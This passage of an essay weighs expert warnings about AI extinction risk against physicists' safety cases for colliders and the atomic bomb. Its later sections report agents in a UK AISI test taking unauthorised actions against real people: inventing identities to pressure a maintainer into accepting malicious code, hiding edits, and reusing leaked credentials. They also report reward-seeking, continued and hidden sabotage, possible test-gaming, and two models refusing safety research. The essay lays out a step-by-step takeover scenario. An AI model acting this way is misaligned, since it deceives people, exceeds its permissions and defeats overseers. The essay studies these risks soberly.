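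The history of the field supports part of this. Herbert Simon, whose ten-year forecast for computer chess took almost forty years to come true, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, meant only the reading of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

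All of these were claims about capability and timing, and all were too early. More recent errors run the other way. In October 2023, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought AI would need more than ten years to have an even chance of solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. An OpenAI model solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years. Mistakes in both directions are a reason to take a wider range of dates seriously, but not to favour the later ones.

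The same survey shows how weak the researchers' intuitions about timing are. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the answers should be close. But the researchers gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

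The insiders have no track record on the danger claim, since nothing like the feared event has happened. Ball's doubt about their expertise is fair here. Someone who trains language models knows how they behave and how fast they are changing, but has no special knowledge of how governments, armies or power grids would respond to a hostile one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, then work among others who share that belief. Such people will easily imagine the change being terrible.

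Selection also works in the other direction, because anyone who was sure that AI would end in disaster would be less likely to take a job building it. Those who do take one have reason to play down the danger, both to keep their salary and to avoid feeling guilty about their work. Nobody has measured which direction has the stronger effect. Ball also mentions a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which astonishes people who develop drugs. A reader who discounts insiders' warnings because they are insiders has equal reason to discount promises like this one.

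### How to weigh a worried expert

How independently the signatories formed their views matters more than how many signed. The 1,324 signatories share employers, friends and reading, so they supply far fewer than 1,324 separate judgements. An extreme case shows that agreement alone can mean little. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the survey's question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Almost a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have published, and some of those people are probably repeating others too.

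We can check what speakers give up more easily than what they believe. By this measure, a researcher who resigns or a biologist who abandons an experiment deserves more attention than a chief executive who asks for rules while raising money. Hinton's departure from Google counts for something, though it would have counted for more if he had been young and needed the salary.

Specific warnings are more useful than general ones because other people can test them. Berg's committee named the experiments it feared, so biologists knew what to study and found that the fear was exaggerated. A bare figure of 10 percent gives researchers nothing to study. A prediction is much more useful, even if it fails, when the researcher describes the behaviour they expect, the kind of system that would show it and a result that would change their mind.

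A person's track record should count only for claims of the same kind. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to doubt his dates, but he also had faith in neural networks when most of the field had given up on them, which is a reason to take him seriously about what they can do. Neither is much evidence for or against his claims about extinction.

Finally, disagreement among experts limits how much a reader can rely on any one expert's estimate. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists were nearly unanimous that it was safe. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the general question, Kauk calculated that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. With answers this spread out, neither the 5 percent median nor the 16 percent mean measures the risk, and nobody can honestly say that the experts have examined the risk and found no cause for concern.

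In the earlier worked example, the worried reader gave practitioners' alarm a likelihood ratio of 4 and the doubtful reader gave it 1.5. The alarm is real and partly independent, and some people made sacrifices to voice it, but it is mostly unspecific. This suggests a ratio near the lower end. The signal would be stronger if researchers who began far apart moved closer together after examining the same evidence. The 2022 tournament gave its experts and superforecasters months to persuade each other and paid them for succeeding, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

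## Whether there is evidence of the danger itself

AI's measured abilities, rapid improvement and large revenues don't show that it is dangerous, since a harmless technology could have all three. The people who build AI do worry that it could cause harm, but how much weight their worry deserves depends on the evidence for it. In two earlier cases, physicists asked whether their own equipment might destroy the world, and they could work out an answer.

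### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction and each heated region heated the next, the reaction would spread around the planet. Hans Bethe and later Emil Konopinski showed that this could not happen, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first atomic test. Hours before that test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

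Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculations in 1946. The reaction can spread only if fusing nitrogen adds more energy to hot air than radiation carries away, so they compared the two. Where they didn't know a quantity, they chose a value that exaggerated the danger, assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react every time they meet. They still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes them.

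"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculated that at around a hundred billion degrees, energy losses would be only about 1.6 times the gains. But by its figures, heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, all of it undergoing fission. The 1945 bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The paper acknowledged a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

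This calculation doesn't yield a probability, so Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million is puzzling. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports asking Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought Compton had made it up off the top of his head and that it was far too large. If Bethe was right, a leading scientist gave a precise probability for the end of the world without basing it on any calculation, even though his colleagues had done a good one.

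### What the Moon shows about colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but added that the collider might produce particles called strangelets. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that journalists began asking about strangelets, even though Wilczek had said that a strangelet disaster was "not plausible".

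A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks, particles that ordinary nuclei lack. A negatively charged one would attract nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow until it consumed the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to examine the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they listed four conditions for a disaster and gave reasons to think each was unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and their charge would have to be negative.

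They also had evidence that relied less on theory, because similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays are fast-moving nuclei from space, and some carry as much energy as particles in a collider. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had struck other iron nuclei there about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet must be extremely small.

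To turn this kind of observation into a limit on the risk, physicists divide the number of collisions planned for the collider by the number of comparable ones that nature has produced without a disaster:

highest plausible risk ≈ collisions in the collider / comparable collisions in nature.

The method works best for another feared disaster, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a different state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years, so the risk could be no more than about 2 in 10³⁶.

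Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the comparison is less exact for strangelets. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws debris forward, like a speeding car hitting a parked one. A strangelet made this way would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up when it hit other nuclei. In RHIC two beams met head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly and survive. The Moon could therefore have escaped a danger that the collider would create.

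To close this gap, Dar and colleagues looked at cosmic rays that hit each other head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas that forms new stars. They would then consume the stars from within, and each star would explode much like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which means the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was at most 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

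The table gives the upper limits for ten years of RHIC. The last column multiplies each limit by six billion, roughly the world's population at the time.

| What has survived | Assumption | Upper limit on the risk | Expected deaths at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space | Nature's collisions are comparable | 2 in 10³⁶ | Practically none |
| The Moon | Least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
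| The Moon | Most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Stars | A strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Stars | The destruction takes up to a billion years | 2 in a million | 12,000 |

### A hundred and twenty deaths

The last column gives Adrian Kent's objection. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, for instance through radiation. By the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population.

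Kent also found that the physicists had misread their own limits. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit on the risk was 2 in a billion a year, which over that long no longer rules out the Earth's destruction. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticized it.

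For comparison, Kent used British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group living nearby below one in a million. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse than killing five people, so a consistent policy would require a risk of global catastrophe well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. That standard is very demanding, and Kent accepted that a discovery might be worth some risk. He objected that nobody had decided in advance how much risk was acceptable, or consulted people with no stake in the experiment.

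None of this means RHIC was dangerous. An upper limit shows only that the risk is no larger than a certain amount, and Kent noted that if current theory is right, the true risk was exactly zero. Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on that theory, which was a stronger argument than the limits the public heard about.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that applies to theory too. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that the reasoning is flawed:

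P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

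One in a thousand is not an especially harsh guess, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 papers in every thousand would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even careful scientists doing dangerous work make serious errors. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

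The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the safety case ignored the anthropic shadow, which is the problem that people can only observe a past they survived, so their survival can make a risk look smaller than it is. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

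Physicists made a stronger safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by combining several arguments. In its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the LHC Safety Assessment Group expected any tiny black holes to decay almost at once. If some were stable, cosmic rays would already have made the same kind, and some of those would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies. A companion study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano showed that any black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in the first argument alone would therefore not make the collider dangerous.

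Mangano later said in a talk that the chance of a black hole disaster was below 1 in 10⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that a physicist has misunderstood something is far greater than that, so the figure is not a reliable measure of the real risk. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make disaster likely. An arithmetical mistake by Giddings and Mangano wouldn't make black holes more dangerous. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest part of their formula to estimate, and their case for further study of the LHC depended on that estimate.

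Their correction matters most for extreme probabilities, so it hardly affects a 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI but should lower an estimate close to 100 percent. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at 99.9 percent. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 5 percent if it is, should lower the figure to about 90 percent.

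### No such calculation exists for AI

Ord and colleagues were correcting an existing calculation, and no such calculation exists for AI. The physicists could list the steps required for a disaster and had well-tested theories about most of them. No theory predicts what aims a much more capable AI system will have after training. There is also no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence, because there is no record of vast numbers of superhuman machines operating without harm.

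People have used today's AI billions of times without a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence about the safety of superhuman AI, since today's systems might be harmless only because they aren't capable enough to do much damage. The Moon's survival was similarly weak evidence about the safety of RHIC, because a strangelet on the Moon might have been harmless only because it was moving too fast to survive.

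The lack of a calculation is not evidence that AI is dangerous, since the atmosphere was just as safe before Bethe's calculation as after it. The lack doesn't make AI safe either, and people have to decide how to act without a calculation.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares judgments about AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. On this view, a rough probability is often all anyone has, and Challenger and AI differ only in degree.

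The difference in degree is large, though. Boisjoly had evidence of small failures in the part that would later fail completely. He had seen soot behind the rubber seals on earlier flights, and the worst of it followed the coldest launch, so he had reason to fear another cold morning.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers the objection that a large enough imagined disaster could justify banning almost anything, however unlikely. It replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. But those probabilities are mostly rough impressions from surveys, which are weak support for the reply. Kent's multiplication has the same weakness. The lowest starting probability in Freitas-Groff's range was 1 in 10,000, which for eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths. That is a strong reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is as high as 1 in 10,000. Small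 failures like Boisjoly's soot would be better evidence.

### What AI systems have done

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across some evidence of the danger in July 2026. It had AI agents try to break into a simulated network, running the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them against real people.

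Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real, publicly used program. It researched the program's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its account details and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

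The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But the activity began on 25 July, and AISI didn't discover it until 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. AISI said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents.

AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to finish within its limits. That mistake explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The figure of 9 runs in 43 is not a rate for ordinary use, because the public version of the model has its filters on and because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused what others had left behind.

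It is unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub, the site where it posted the code, was "genuinely real". Yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. For AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when they asked it separately.

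This makes it harder to explain the incident as a misunderstanding, although the replay was also a test and the model may have treated it as one. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that they were in a test. Their better behaviour could mean that they are safer or only that they are better at recognising tests.

A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, suggests one way such behaviour could arise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards good results. Developers hope the model learns to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which usually looks the same from outside.

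In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose what the grader wanted.

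This is evidence that training can make a model pursue something other than what its users want, which is a mild form of misalignment. But Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, and they themselves gave the models the conflicting beliefs. Safety training might also weaken the effect.

Other tests have been more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. It confirmed no case of sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to take part in the research.

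AISI later ran similar tests on Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model did not start any sabotage on its own. But when testers gave it a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors and frequently tried to hide this. Models are seldom in that position, but the agents that picked up other agents' accounts in July were in a similar one.

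### Why METR judged the present risk low

Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, whose measurements of AI progress are widely quoted, published a review of that statement on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

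A skeptic can fairly cite this review against anyone who says that current models are about to kill everybody. But METR's case for safety depends on the models' limited abilities, so it will weaken as they improve, and METR's own charts show those abilities growing fast. The case for the colliders' safety doesn't depend on how well the colliders work. If METR had found that the models were safe because they reliably behaved well, its conclusion would be much more useful for predicting how safe stronger models will be.

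### The steps between misconduct and catastrophe

Skeptics reply that these tests are artificial. AISI gave its agents a hacking task, turned off the filters and gave them internet access, and some of them hacked. This is a good reason not to treat the results as a forecast of everyday behaviour, but a weaker reason to ignore them, because engineers who crash a car into a wall in a laboratory also learn something about ordinary roads. The July attack also went beyond the test because it targeted real people who had not agreed to take part.

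Critics also point out that inventing a few online identities is a very long way from killing eight billion people. Gary Marcus made this complaint in his September 2026 reply to Anderson Cooper. He thinks people who predict extinction assert the steps in between without showing they would happen. The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects an earlier step. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he maintains that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. Evidence of bad behaviour doesn't answer his objection, which is about capability.

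The physicists had dealt with a similar sequence of steps. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) sets out the strangelet disaster as a chain of ifs, in which strangelets would have to exist, form stable lumps, carry a negative charge and come out of the collider. The danger claim about AI can be set out in the same way:

1. Companies build systems that are better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking.
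2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend.
3. The developers fail to notice, or notice and carry on.
4. The systems gain so much power that people cannot stop them.
5. They use that power in a way that kills nearly everyone.

Trends in AI's abilities make the first step more plausible. The July incident and the reward-seeking study support weak versions of the second, and AISI took three days to notice anything, which is some evidence for the third. But there is almost no direct evidence for the fourth step, since a single maintainer stopped the worst attack by declining some code, and there is none for the fifth. Marcus is right that people mostly argue for these last two steps from first principles.

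Moderate disagreements about each step lead to very different overall probabilities. Someone who gives every step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 3 percent overall. At 80 percent a step, the result is 33 percent. The strangelet scenario was much easier to dismiss because physicists had good reasons to think each of its steps was unlikely. Researchers can't fully test the fourth step of the AI scenario, because confirming it would mean causing the disaster. They can test parts of it, such as whether an agent can copy itself to other computers or keep control of them once people try to remove it.

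The incidents should raise a reader's estimate of the danger somewhat, because they are more likely if advanced AI will be hard to control than if it will be easy. But they could happen in either case, and engineers may learn from the small failures and fix them, as LeCun expects.

### Have the warnings about AI already failed?

Skeptics also say that people have predicted disaster from AI for years and have been wrong each time. Checking this claim requires separating predictions from precautions. A driver who puts on a seat belt isn't predicting a crash, and arriving safely doesn't show that the driver was wrong to wear it.

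In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, and said nothing about extinction. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

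The warning about GPT-2 itself was largely a false alarm, though it was cautious and the harm it described was modest. The broader concern was reasonable, since people now use AI to write large amounts of spam and fake news.

Signatories of the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but they gave no date for a disaster and did not say that the next model would cause one. Laboratories have since trained far more powerful systems without a catastrophe, which counts slightly against the more worried signatories. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe by now at 10 percent would have given a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe, and someone who had put it at 0.1 percent would have given 99.9 percent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, too close to 1 to favour the lower estimate by much.

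Some proposals for regulation have held up less well. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations as possible threats to humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. It wanted these models to undergo outside audits, and developers to stop work on any they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download, had passed the lower figure before the proposal came out. Many other models have passed it since, and none has caused a catastrophe.

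The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction, so events haven't strictly refuted it. But its threshold implied a judgement about where danger might begin, and it was far too low. If campaigners demand drastic rules for models that turn out to be harmless, legislators have good reason to be more doubtful about the next threshold those campaigners propose.

The deadlines for the best-known predictions of superhuman AI have not yet passed. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail until 2043.
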